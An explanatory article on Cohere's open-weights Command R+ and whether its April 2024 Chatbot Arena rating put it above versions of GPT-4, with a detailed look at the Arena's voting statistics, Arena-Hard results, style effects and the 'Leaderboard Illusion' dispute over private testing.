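# Command R+ and the First Open-Weights Model Ranked Above a GPT-4 Version on Chatbot Arena (April 2024)

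## What was Command R+, and what was claimed for it in April 2024?

Command R+ is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The Toronto company Cohere released it on 4 April 2024, selling online access and letting anyone download the model. On 9 April it took sixth place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots by popular vote. Several commentators reported that it was the first downloadable model to rank above a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. This was news because the field had measured other models against GPT-4 since March 2023. People called any rival with scores near GPT-4's a "GPT-4-class model", as Tom's Guide observed in *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*.

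Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. A model has open weights if its developer publishes those numbers for download, even if the licence restricts their use. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately, study its internals or train it further. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users can only send it text and read its replies. The leading models of early 2024, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini, were all closed.

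Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The research group LMSYS ran the site in 2024, using the votes to calculate a rating for each model and publishing the ranking.

OpenAI kept revising GPT-4 and gave each fixed version, or snapshot, a date. GPT-4-0314 is from March 2023 and GPT-4-0613 is from June 2023. Two previews of a revised model, GPT-4 Turbo, followed in November 2023 and January 2024. The leaderboard had one entry for the original GPT-4 until December 2023, when LMSYS's update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced separate entries for the March and June snapshots. A model could then rank above one GPT-4 version and below another, so the claims about Command R+ depend on which version it was compared with.

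### The model

Cohere's customers are businesses. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez (2024), presented the model in *Cohere Introduces Command R+* as a way to move company projects from trial to everyday use. Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+* lists 104 billion parameters and a context length of 128,000 tokens, which is the number of word fragments the model can take in at once. The model handles text only. Cohere optimised it for ten languages (English, French, Spanish, Italian, German, Brazilian Portuguese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Simplified Chinese) and included thirteen more in the first stage of training.

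Cohere designed Command R+ mainly for retrieval-augmented generation and tool use. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages from a source such as a firm's own files, and the model answers from those passages instead of from what it learned in training. By default, Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant, then predicts which of those it will cite, writes the answer, and inserts markers that link statements to their passages. For tool use, the model receives a list of available tools, such as a web search, and writes out which to run and with what inputs. It can chain several of these calls and try again when one fails.

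Most of the evidence at launch concerned these jobs and came from Cohere's own tests. People compared summaries with citations on a private set of 250 documents, and further tests covered multi-step search questions, function calls and translation. Gomez called the model "competitive with significantly more expensive models on key business-critical capabilities". Analytics India Magazine's *Who Needs OpenAI's GPT-4?* listed Command R+ at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Gomez did not claim that Command R+ equalled GPT-4 in general conversation.

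Command R+'s scores on standard academic tests also gave little reason to expect its later Chatbot Arena ranking. On the Open LLM leaderboard, which averages six of these tests, it scored 74.6, while DBRX Instruct, an open-weights model Databricks had launched a week earlier, scored 74.5. Cohere's comparison table left out Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, then the highest-ranked open-weights model on Chatbot Arena. Cohere warned that these tests do not measure the quality of open-ended answers, and said the Arena was still evaluating the model on that.

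Command R+ was practical for a laboratory to download, but less so for a household. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 208 gigabytes. Ollama, a service for running models locally, offers a version that stores most weights in about four bits each and takes up 59 gigabytes, which is still more than an ordinary graphics card holds. Sebastian Ruder, then a researcher at Cohere, pointed out in *Command R+* (2024) that some rivals were harder to fit in memory, such as DBRX, with 132 billion parameters, and Grok-1, with 314 billion. Both use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them must still be held in memory.

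### The licence

Cohere published the weights under a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-NC 4.0, with an addendum on acceptable use. Anyone may copy and modify the model, and share the original or a modified version, for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. The licence defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Permission ends automatically for anyone who breaks the terms, but Cohere cannot otherwise revoke it.

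A university group could therefore fine-tune Command R+, study its internals and release the result. A company needed a separate agreement to use the model for customer service, even on its own machines, or to sell its outputs. When a user called mrfakename asked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whether the restriction covered hosting or outputs, a member of Cohere's research arm answered that it covered both. Cohere's current acceptable-use policy also prohibits generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, which rules out the common practice of training one product on another model's answers. Companies that wanted broader rights could negotiate with Cohere, and Gomez told them to "just reach out", according to the daily newsletter AINews (2024).

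"Open weights" describes this arrangement accurately, and Cohere used the term itself. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, also used it on release day in *llm-command-r* (Willison, 2024), adding "non commercial/research only" in brackets. Many others, including AINews, wrote "open source". That label is harder to defend because the Open Source Initiative, whose definition most programmers accept, does not allow a licence to exclude commercial use. For that reason, VIPS does not call the model open source in its teaching page. Users on Hugging Face had made the same point about Command R, the smaller model Cohere released in March 2024, when they asked for a permissive licence "so it could be open sourced". Cohere replied that it had released those weights specifically for non-commercial work.

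Another objection concerns disclosure. The OSAI Index, a project that grades how open AI systems are, found no source code or paper for Command R+, and no account of its training data in the model card. Outsiders could use the finished model but could not rebuild it. Cohere has since loosened the terms for some of its models, and offers Command A+, released in May 2026, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

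### Open models on the Arena before April 2024

Eleven months earlier, open models had been rated far below GPT-4. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) reported "a substantial gap" between three proprietary models and the rest. GPT-4 was rated 1274, and the best open model, LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B, was rated 1083. GPT-4 won 82% of their head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties. In the open models' defense, LMSYS noted that they were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

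By late March 2024, most of that gap to the older GPT-4 snapshots had closed. In the table that Tom's Guide printed, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat had 1148 points, ten fewer than GPT-4-0613 and 37 fewer than GPT-4-0314. Claude 3 Opus and the two GPT-4 Turbo previews led the table with around 1250 points each, still about a hundred more than Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Seventeen of the top twenty models were proprietary.

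Cohere released Command R+ on Thursday 4 April. A day later, LMSYS still described Qwen1.5-72B as the best open model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, in a post preserved in *lmarena.ai (formerly lmsys.org)*, LunarCrush's archive of the group's messages on X. Command R+'s Arena result came out at 09:30 UTC on Tuesday 9 April. Less than ten hours later, LMSYS announced that a new version of GPT-4 Turbo had entered the Arena.

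### The wordings of the claim

LMSYS used the most cautious wording. Its post ranked Command R+ sixth, "matching GPT-4-0314 level by 13K+ human votes", and called it "undoubtedly the best open model on the leaderboard now". The post did not claim that Command R+ beat GPT-4-0314, and it named no other GPT-4 snapshot.

Others made slightly stronger claims the same day and in the days after. Willison (2024) wrote in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that Command R+ was the highest-ranked non-proprietary model and was "beating one of the GPT-4s". Ruder, who had worked on the launch, described it as "outperforming some versions of GPT-4". *GPT4 is king again, New Mixtral 8x22B + First finetune* (2024), the show notes of the weekly podcast ThursdAI, opens by saying that Command R+ jumps over GPT-4, but further down limits the claim to "last year GPT4 versions".

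The Chinese site DataLearner reported a rating of 1194 for Command R+ from 13,000 votes, above both GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613. The headline of its article, *开源模型进展迅猛!最新开源不可商用模型Command R+在大模型匿名投票得分上已经超过GPT-4-Turbo!* (2024), is wrong to put the model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, as the article's own text makes clear. By the printed scores, two GPT-4 snapshots ranked below Command R+, which matches Ruder's "some". LMSYS treated the narrow lead over GPT-4-0314 as a tie, which leaves only one snapshot below Command R+ and matches Willison's "one of the GPT-4s". Which count is right depends on how much uncertainty 13,000 votes leave in the ratings.

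Nobody had grounds to say that Command R+ had passed GPT-4 as OpenAI was then selling it. Both Turbo previews stayed well ahead.

| GPT-4 version | Date of version | Place relative to Command R+ on 9 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 | Level (LMSYS) or just below (DataLearner) |
| GPT-4-0613 | June 2023 | Below |
| GPT-4-1106-preview (Turbo) | November 2023 | Above |
| GPT-4-0125-preview (Turbo) | January 2024 | Above |
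| GPT-4-Turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | Not yet ranked |

Judging by the March table, the other three models ahead of Command R+ were probably Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. ZDNET reported in *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* (2024) that the new GPT-4 Turbo immediately took first place on Thursday 11 April. By the end of the week, three versions of GPT-4 ranked above Command R+.

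### Was it the first?

ThursdAI and the newsletter Interconnects used the word "first", which LMSYS did not use in its post. Interconnects' *The end of the “best open LLM”* describes Command R+ as "the first openly available model that has beaten any GPT-4 version" on the Arena.

The claim that Command R+ was the first open-weights model to rank above a version of GPT-4 holds up if models are ranked by score. It placed sixth in April 2024. Vicuna-13B had placed fourth in May 2023, with two more open models right behind it, but only thirteen models were ranked then, and Vicuna was almost 200 points below GPT-4. The scores of the models that LMSYS later called the best open model make an earlier first unlikely. In December 2023 LMSYS gave that title to Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat. Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral, overtook Tulu within days, when it was winning about half its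 contests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model. Qwen1.5-72B took the title in February 2024, level with the closed Mistral Medium, and was still ten points below the lowest GPT-4 snapshot in late March.

The claim also depends on what counts as open. Interconnects asked whether a model with a strict non-commercial licence can be the "best open model". LMSYS had long treated such models as open in practice. In May 2023 it listed Vicuna-13B as non-commercial but still grouped it with the open-source models. Command R+ does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. A company with no agreement with Cohere would have had to fall back on Qwen1.5-72B, which DataLearner recommended because its licence allowed free commercial use. That model had not ranked above any version of GPT-4.

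ThursdAI also limited the claim to general evaluation by people, as opposed to narrow fields such as coding or medicine, where open models had already beaten GPT-4. This condition is sensible because a high benchmark score can mean little. To demonstrate this, LMSYS trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Llama-rephraser, on reworded test questions, and reported in November 2023 that it matched GPT-4's scores on three well-known benchmarks.

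## Did the votes put Command R+ above GPT-4?

The votes put Command R+ above one GPT-4 snapshot (GPT-4-0613), roughly level with another (GPT-4-0314), and well behind the GPT-4 Turbo versions. The certainty of each result depends on how LMSYS turned votes into ratings and how much it allowed for chance.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena picks two models at random for each contest. The visitor can vote for one of the two answers, a tie, or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting with both models before voting, and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS filtered out conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its developer. The site also limited the number of votes from each internet address, according to the blog 01.me (2024).

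LMSYS chose pairs of models at random, but favoured pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. It then gave votes on rarely chosen pairs extra weight to compensate. This saved few votes in estimating the ratings. In a simulation, plain random sampling needed 17,200 votes to reach a precision that the targeted method reached with 16,400.

Raw win rates would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. LMSYS therefore used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, written ξ. The difference between two strengths determines how often each side should win:

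P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Equal strengths give 50%. LMSYS looked for the set of strengths that made the recorded votes most probable, and LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only differences matter here, since adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. For the leaderboard, LMSYS converted the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, where one unit of ξ is about 174 points. If d is A's lead in points, the formula becomes:

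P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Command R+ therefore didn't need many direct matchups with GPT-4-0314 for the two to be comparable. Its results against Mistral Large, for example, also counted, because Mistral Large had been matched against GPT-4-0314 too. The drawback is that the method assumes one number describes a model's strength against every opponent. If voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of ratings could reproduce that. LMSYS noted that a robust error formula keeps the confidence intervals valid even when the assumption fails. The predicted result for a particular pair can still be inaccurate.

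Before December 2023, LMSYS used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for players who improve or decline. A fixed snapshot of a language model does neither, so the Bradley-Terry model can weight all votes equally, whatever their order. LMSYS found that switching to Bradley-Terry made the ratings much more stable. The switch was also why LMSYS listed GPT-4's snapshots separately, because the new model assumes fixed strength and OpenAI had changed GPT-4 between snapshots.

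### From ratings to ranks

A different 13,000 visitors would have produced slightly different ratings, so each rating comes with a confidence interval. LMSYS estimated these intervals by bootstrapping. Many times over, it drew votes at random from its collection, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratings. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. In its paper, LMSYS preferred the robust error formula for large samples, but the two methods gave nearly identical intervals. In simulations with known model strengths, the intervals contained the true values about as often as they should.

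LMSYS's *Chat with Open Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are statistically better than it. Model A is statistically better than model B if the lower end of A's interval is above the upper end of B's. The developer lisabdunlap applied the same rule in *per_task_results*, an update to the leaderboard's code from 11 April 2024, and left out any model with 2,000 votes or fewer.

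Under this rule, several models can share a rank. In the table Tom's Guide printed in late March, Claude 3 Opus had 1253 points, the two GPT-4 Turbo previews had 1251 and 1248, and all three ranked first. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, was six points behind GPT-4-0314. The article's text lists the two models as tied for sixth, but its table lists Haiku as seventh.

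The rule also gives each model the best rank that the votes allow, and LMSYS designed it to rarely understate a model's performance. "Sixth" therefore means that five models were convincingly better than Command R+. Others could have been better too, but without enough votes to show it. New models benefit slightly, because fewer votes mean a wider interval with a higher upper end. Command R+ had about 13,000 votes, more than the January 2024 average of 8,000 per model but far fewer than the older GPT-4 snapshots.

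### Command R+ against each GPT-4 version

DataLearner's article on the 9 April leaderboard gives Command R+'s rating, 1194, but not those of the GPT-4 snapshots. The table below uses the other models' ratings and votes from late March. Its last two columns are rough calculations from the votes and the rating formula, not LMSYS's figures.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Approximate 95% interval | Expected score for Command R+ |
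|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 33,250 | ±4 | 42% |
| GPT-4-1106-preview (Turbo) | 1251 | 54,141 | ±3 | 42% |
| GPT-4-0125-preview (Turbo) | 1248 | 34,825 | ±4 | 42% |
| Gemini Pro | 1203 | 12,476 | ±6 | 49% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 | 32,761 | ±4 | 49% |
| Command R+ | 1194 | about 13,000 | ±6 | – |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1185 | 33,499 | ±4 | 51% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1158 | 51,860 | ±3 | 55% |

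The expected score is the share of votes that Command R+ should win against each model, with a tie counting as half a win. Against GPT-4-0314, Command R+ has a lead of 9 points, which gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−9/400)), or 0.513. A lead of 36 points gives 0.552, and a deficit of 59 points gives 0.416.

With 13,000 votes, Command R+'s rating has an estimated 95% interval of about 6 points either way. When a model wins about half its contests, the standard error of its win rate after n votes is √(0.25/n), which here is 0.44 percentage points. The 95% interval for the win rate is therefore 0.86 percentage points either way, and near 50%, one rating point corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of win rate. This estimate ignores ties, which make the true interval narrower, and lopsided contests, which make it wider.

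**GPT-4 Turbo.** Command R+ was 54 points behind one GPT-4 Turbo preview and 57 behind the other, many times the margin of error. It would have won about 42% of its votes against either. The version that OpenAI released on 9 April was even further ahead and went straight to first place. ZDNET quotes LMSYS's figure of over 8,000 votes for that version, which would give an interval of about 8 points either way. An interval of that size could make the order at the top of the table uncertain, but it is much smaller than the gap to Command R+.

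Command R+ was very probably ahead of **GPT-4-0613**. Its rating interval runs from 1188 to 1200, and GPT-4-0613's runs from 1155 to 1161. LMSYS pointed out that a ranking strictly needs wider intervals that hold for all models at once, but these two would not touch even if both were twice as wide. The main remaining doubt is that the two ratings come from different dates. To draw level, GPT-4-0613 would have had to gain 36 points in two weeks, with more than 50,000 votes already keeping its rating stable. DataLearner also reported Command R+ above it on the 9 April leaderboard itself.

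The comparison with GPT-4-0314 is close, and the result depends on the test. GPT-4-0314's confidence interval runs up to about 1189 and Command R+'s starts at 1188. They overlap by less than a point, so the two models tie under LMSYS's rule. That rule is stricter than the usual test, which is whether the difference between the two ratings could be zero. The margin of error for that difference is about 7 points, so a 9-point lead would just exceed it.

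I would still call it a tie, because ratings shift between updates and a change of two or three points in either one would change the result. An undated comparison page from the software vendor Lunary lists 1189 for Command R+ and 1186 for GPT-4-0314. The page is a weak source, and even if its figures are right, a 3-point lead is well within the noise. Confirming a lead that small would take around 100,000 votes for each model.

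LMSYS announced that Command R+ ranked sixth, but applying its ranking rule to the ratings and intervals in the table gives joint fourth, because the interval for Command R+ overlaps those of Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. LMSYS's own figures for 9 April therefore probably differed from these by a few points, which is another reason to distrust small differences here.

Outsiders could check the calculation at the time. LMSYS (2024) had a policy of publishing its ranking code, and the blog 01.me noted that by 13 April anyone could download the cleaned votes up to 10 April. The blog concluded that Command R+ matched GPT-4 but was still behind GPT-4 Turbo.

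### Why the June 2023 GPT-4 rated below the March one

GPT-4-0613 was the newer of the two older snapshots, yet it had the lower rating. LMSYS was surprised by this when it separated them in December 2023 and found the March version at 1201 and the June version at 1152. OpenAI had switched its service from one to the other on 27 June, and the March version had then left the Arena. LMSYS offered three possible explanations:

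- The Arena's users, or the prompts they typed, had changed after the switch.
- The March version had never faced the models that joined later, which may have made the comparison unfair.
- Users really did prefer the March version.

To find out, LMSYS brought GPT-4-0314 back and paired it with newer models, including its successor. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. LMSYS did not determine the cause in that update.

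By late March 2024, the gap between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 had shrunk from 49 points to 27. This suggests that some of the original difference may have come from the missing match-ups or from changes among users, although the field of opponents had also changed. But 27 points is still far more than chance would produce with so many votes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had gone through a similar update, and its June version rated slightly higher than its March version, at 1112 against 1106. A general change in the Arena's users would therefore have had to lower one OpenAI model's rating but not the other's. A real preference for the March version of GPT-4 seems the most likely explanation for most of the remaining gap.

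However, the June version scored higher than the March version on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with GPT-4 as the judge. The scores were 9.18 and 8.96, according to the model table in lisabdunlap's update.

The low rating of GPT-4-0613 made it easier for Command R+ to rank above a GPT-4 version, because it had to beat 1158 instead of the March 2023 version's 1185. By late March, the closed models Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku were already above GPT-4-0613, and Mistral Large was one point below it. Command R+ would still have ranked above GPT-4 if LMSYS had kept one entry for both versions, since an average weighted by votes would have put that entry at about 1169. Command R+ tied with the March 2023 version.

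## What does an Arena rank show about a model's ability?

An Arena rank shows which model's answers the site's visitors preferred. For Command R+, those preferences did not match its results on harder prompts or on tests with fixed answers. Ten days after the ranking, LMSYS published a test of difficult prompts on which Command R+ scored below both older GPT-4 snapshots.

### The case for the votes

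The questions in a fixed test circulate online, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Arena prompts are harder to train on in advance because visitors write their own. LMSYS sorted the site's early prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medicine, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the total. Visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing, so a well-known name can't influence their choice.

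To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 past contests between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

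Ordinary voters were therefore almost as reliable as experts, but they rated the weaker models too highly. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 81% of its contests with Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. LMSYS found that the experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. Voters agreed with the experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and LMSYS attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. Ruder similarly worried that confident but false answers can fool voters and that short chats often don't reveal a model's more advanced abilities. The models in this check were also unevenly matched, so agreement may be lower for a pair as close as Command R+ and GPT-4-0314.

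### The same models on harder prompts

*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, posted on 19 April 2024, describes how LMSYS built its harder test, Arena-Hard, from Arena prompts. LMSYS sorted 200,000 prompts into more than 4,000 topics. Language models then scored each prompt out of seven, with one point for each quality it had, such as complexity or a need for specialist knowledge. LMSYS kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least six points and drew two prompts from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are well-defined technical problems.

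Each model answered all 500 prompts, and a GPT-4 Turbo preview judged each answer against GPT-4-0314's. The judge first generated its own answer to the prompt, then picked one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. It compared every pair twice, in both orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever answer came first or second. A model's score is its estimated win rate against GPT-4-0314, which scores 50 by definition.

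| Model | Arena rating, spring 2024 | Arena-Hard score | 95% interval | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 | 46.8 | 44.7–49.0 | 552 |
| Command R+ | 1194 | 33.1 | 31.0–35.3 | 541 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1185 | 50.0 | – | 423 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1158 | 37.9 | 35.7–39.9 | 354 |
| Mistral Large | 1157 | 37.7 | 35.8–40.3 | 400 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1148 | 36.1 | 33.6–38.3 | 474 |

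Command R+ scored below GPT-4-0613 on Arena-Hard, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The rating formula converts their win rates to ratings 122 points below GPT-4-0314 for Command R+ and 86 points below it for GPT-4-0613. Command R+ thus trailed GPT-4-0613 by 36 points on Arena-Hard, after leading it by 36 on the Arena. The two scales differ slightly because Arena-Hard gives extra weight to big wins and losses, but the order of the two models clearly flipped.

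The choice of judge may have contributed to this. LMSYS warned that a GPT-4 judge could favour GPT-4's answers, and repeated the test for nine models with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. GPT-4-0613 fell from 37.9 to 30.6, while Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8 to 63.6. Command R+ was not among the nine, so its position against GPT-4-0613 under a different judge is unknown. Claude was probably the worse judge, because it was lenient about mistakes in code and mathematics. On LMSYS's measure, its verdicts also agreed with the Arena ranking only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4 Turbo.

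Command R+ also scored below Mistral Large, which it had led by 37 points on the Arena, and favouritism towards GPT-4 would not explain that. Qwen1.5-72B, which had trailed Command R+ by 46 points on the Arena, also scored higher, though within the margin of error. Short answers do not explain Command R+'s loss either, although this judge tended to favour longer ones. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in detail, its win rate rose from 23% to 30%.

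Arena-Hard usually orders models much as human voters do, though Command R+ was an exception. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reported a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. But this correlation measures agreement about preferences, and *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of AI judges, found that the judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of quality.

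Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge. The best known in 2024 was MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. LLM Stats' *GPT-4 vs Command R+* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 75.7% for Command R+. It also lists higher scores for GPT-4 on HellaSwag and Winogrande, two tests of common sense.

These scores may come from different test set-ups, which can affect the results. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which tested many models under uniform conditions, reports 82.4% for GPT-4-0613, four points below the published figure. Even against that lower score, Command R+ would be almost seven points behind. Qwen1.5-72B, at 77.4%, would be slightly ahead of Command R+, as on Arena-Hard. Ruder pointed out that MMLU contains errors and that recent models had probably seen some of its questions in training.

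Arena votes could also understate what Command R+ did well. Ruder noted that the Arena has few prompts that involve retrieval or tool use, the model's main purposes. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, a small fraction of what the model could read at once. Command R+ beat GPT-4 Turbo on citation accuracy in Cohere's own tests and, Ruder reported, on public tests of tool use.

### Length, easy prompts and language

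Voters tend to prefer longer answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis from August of that year, the group measured this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length alone, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A − γz))

Here z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then standardized, and γ is its weight, estimated from the votes. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones. LMSYS also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had a weight of 0.249, eight times that of lists, the formatting feature with the largest weight.

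The correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS did not list a corrected rank for Command R+. On Arena-Hard, its answers were 28% longer than GPT-4-0314's and 53% longer than GPT-4-0613's, so length probably helped it against both if it wrote at similar length on the Arena. But models with long answers did not always fall in the corrected ranking. Claude 3 Opus averaged the same 541 tokens as Command R+ on Arena-Hard, and it rose two places when LMSYS corrected for length alone.

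LMSYS also cautioned that a longer answer can be better, for instance when it shows the reasoning behind a solution. Removing the whole effect of length may therefore remove some real quality. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone.

Easy prompts make it hard to tell models apart. In an early test with a GPT-4 Turbo judge, LMSYS found that GPT-4-0613 won 97% of its contests with Llama-2-70b-chat on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. For *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used a language model to score over a million Arena prompts on the seven qualities from Arena-Hard, and only about 20% had six or more. Some prompts were just greetings such as "hello". When LMSYS thinned out the most common prompts in May 2024, it removed 8.6% of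 the votes.

Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open-weights model from Meta, performed about as well as GPT-4-0314 on the Arena's English ranking in May 2024, but dropped sharply when they counted only hard prompts. It scored 20.6 on Arena-Hard. A tie with GPT-4-0314 on the Arena was therefore weak evidence that Command R+ or any other model could match it on difficult work.

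Easy prompts mostly narrow the gaps between models' ratings. They don't by themselves put a weaker model ahead, so Command R+'s 36-point lead over GPT-4-0613 needs another explanation, such as style, language or a real advantage in everyday conversation.

Language may explain why Command R+ did better on the Arena than on Arena-Hard. Cohere had optimised the model for ten languages, and the share of Arena prompts in English was falling. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of the total in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024. The Arena had also just introduced a separate Chinese ranking. Arena-Hard's prompts are in English, so it would not measure a multilingual advantage.

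Chinese prompts alone probably can't explain the lead over GPT-4-0613. The ratings imply that Command R+ would score 55.2% against that snapshot. If 16.4% of the prompts were Chinese and the two models did equally well on the rest, Command R+ would have to score about 82% on the Chinese ones, roughly as well as GPT-4 did against Vicuna-13B in May 2023. A score of 58% on Chinese prompts would be enough to explain the nine-point lead over GPT-4-0314, which is much more believable. Ruder placed Command R+ behind GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the Chinese ranking, but didn't say which GPT-4 snapshot he meant.

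The hypothesis that other languages helped Command R+ can be tested with the Arena's English-only ranking, which LMSYS used in April 2024 to check Arena-Hard. If the hypothesis is right, Command R+'s lead over the GPT-4 snapshots should be smaller in that ranking. Anyone can also make the comparison from LMSYS's public log of votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the version released on 14 August 2024, which covers 1.8 million contests since April 2023. It lists the models, the vote, the time, the prompt's language and difficulty, and the length of each answer, but leaves out the text of the conversations. The log would also allow a correction for length in Command R+'s contests with each GPT-4 snapshot.

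### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also influence their own ratings. Singh and colleagues studied about two million contests and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025, and argued that the Arena favoured a few large companies. They had a stake in the matter because eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm. They disclose that they had submitted Command R+ to the Arena, and say that Cohere did no private testing there before 2025, when it ran some for this study.

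"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper, mainly criticizes the Arena for letting some companies test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the best result. It reports 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Every measured rating contains some luck, so the highest of several is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good.

To measure the gain from private testing on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the 17-point difference. With intervals that wide, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about six points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and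 1097, but that gap reflects both luck and real differences between the versions. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but it gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, so the live experiment is the better guide.

Singh and colleagues raised two further problems with how the Arena treated models:

- **Sampling.** On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. More contests mean more votes and more user prompts to learn from.
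- **Retirement.** The Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of prompts changed was enough to alter the final order.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also showed how a developer could use Arena data to improve a model's results on similar prompts. Raising the data's share of a small model's training from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model got much better at Arena-style prompts without gaining general knowledge.

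LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and calculated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, a gain that shrinks as new votes arrive. It objected that Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, is not the Arena. It also said that any developer could test privately, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, including vision models.

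LMArena was right about the overlapping intervals and that private testing was public knowledge. The rules LMSYS (2024) published on 1 March let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But the May 2024 version did not say that a company could test many variants of one model and choose among them. LMArena promised to state this explicitly, which suggests that the policy had been unclear.

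None of this gives much reason to doubt Command R+'s position in April 2024. GPT-4-0314 is older than the Arena, so OpenAI could not have chosen it through private tests there. If Cohere's account of its own testing is right, it did not choose Command R+ that way either. In its reply, LMArena disputes how much Cohere tested in 2025 but does not claim that Cohere tested privately before then.

The risk became more obvious in April 2025. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters and had not made this clear enough. Arena tightened its policy in response. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any developer may test several variants, and a score from before release stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.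 It has not adopted the paper's first recommendation, to publish every private result. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only variants that their developers release can get a public score.

### Did the voters change?

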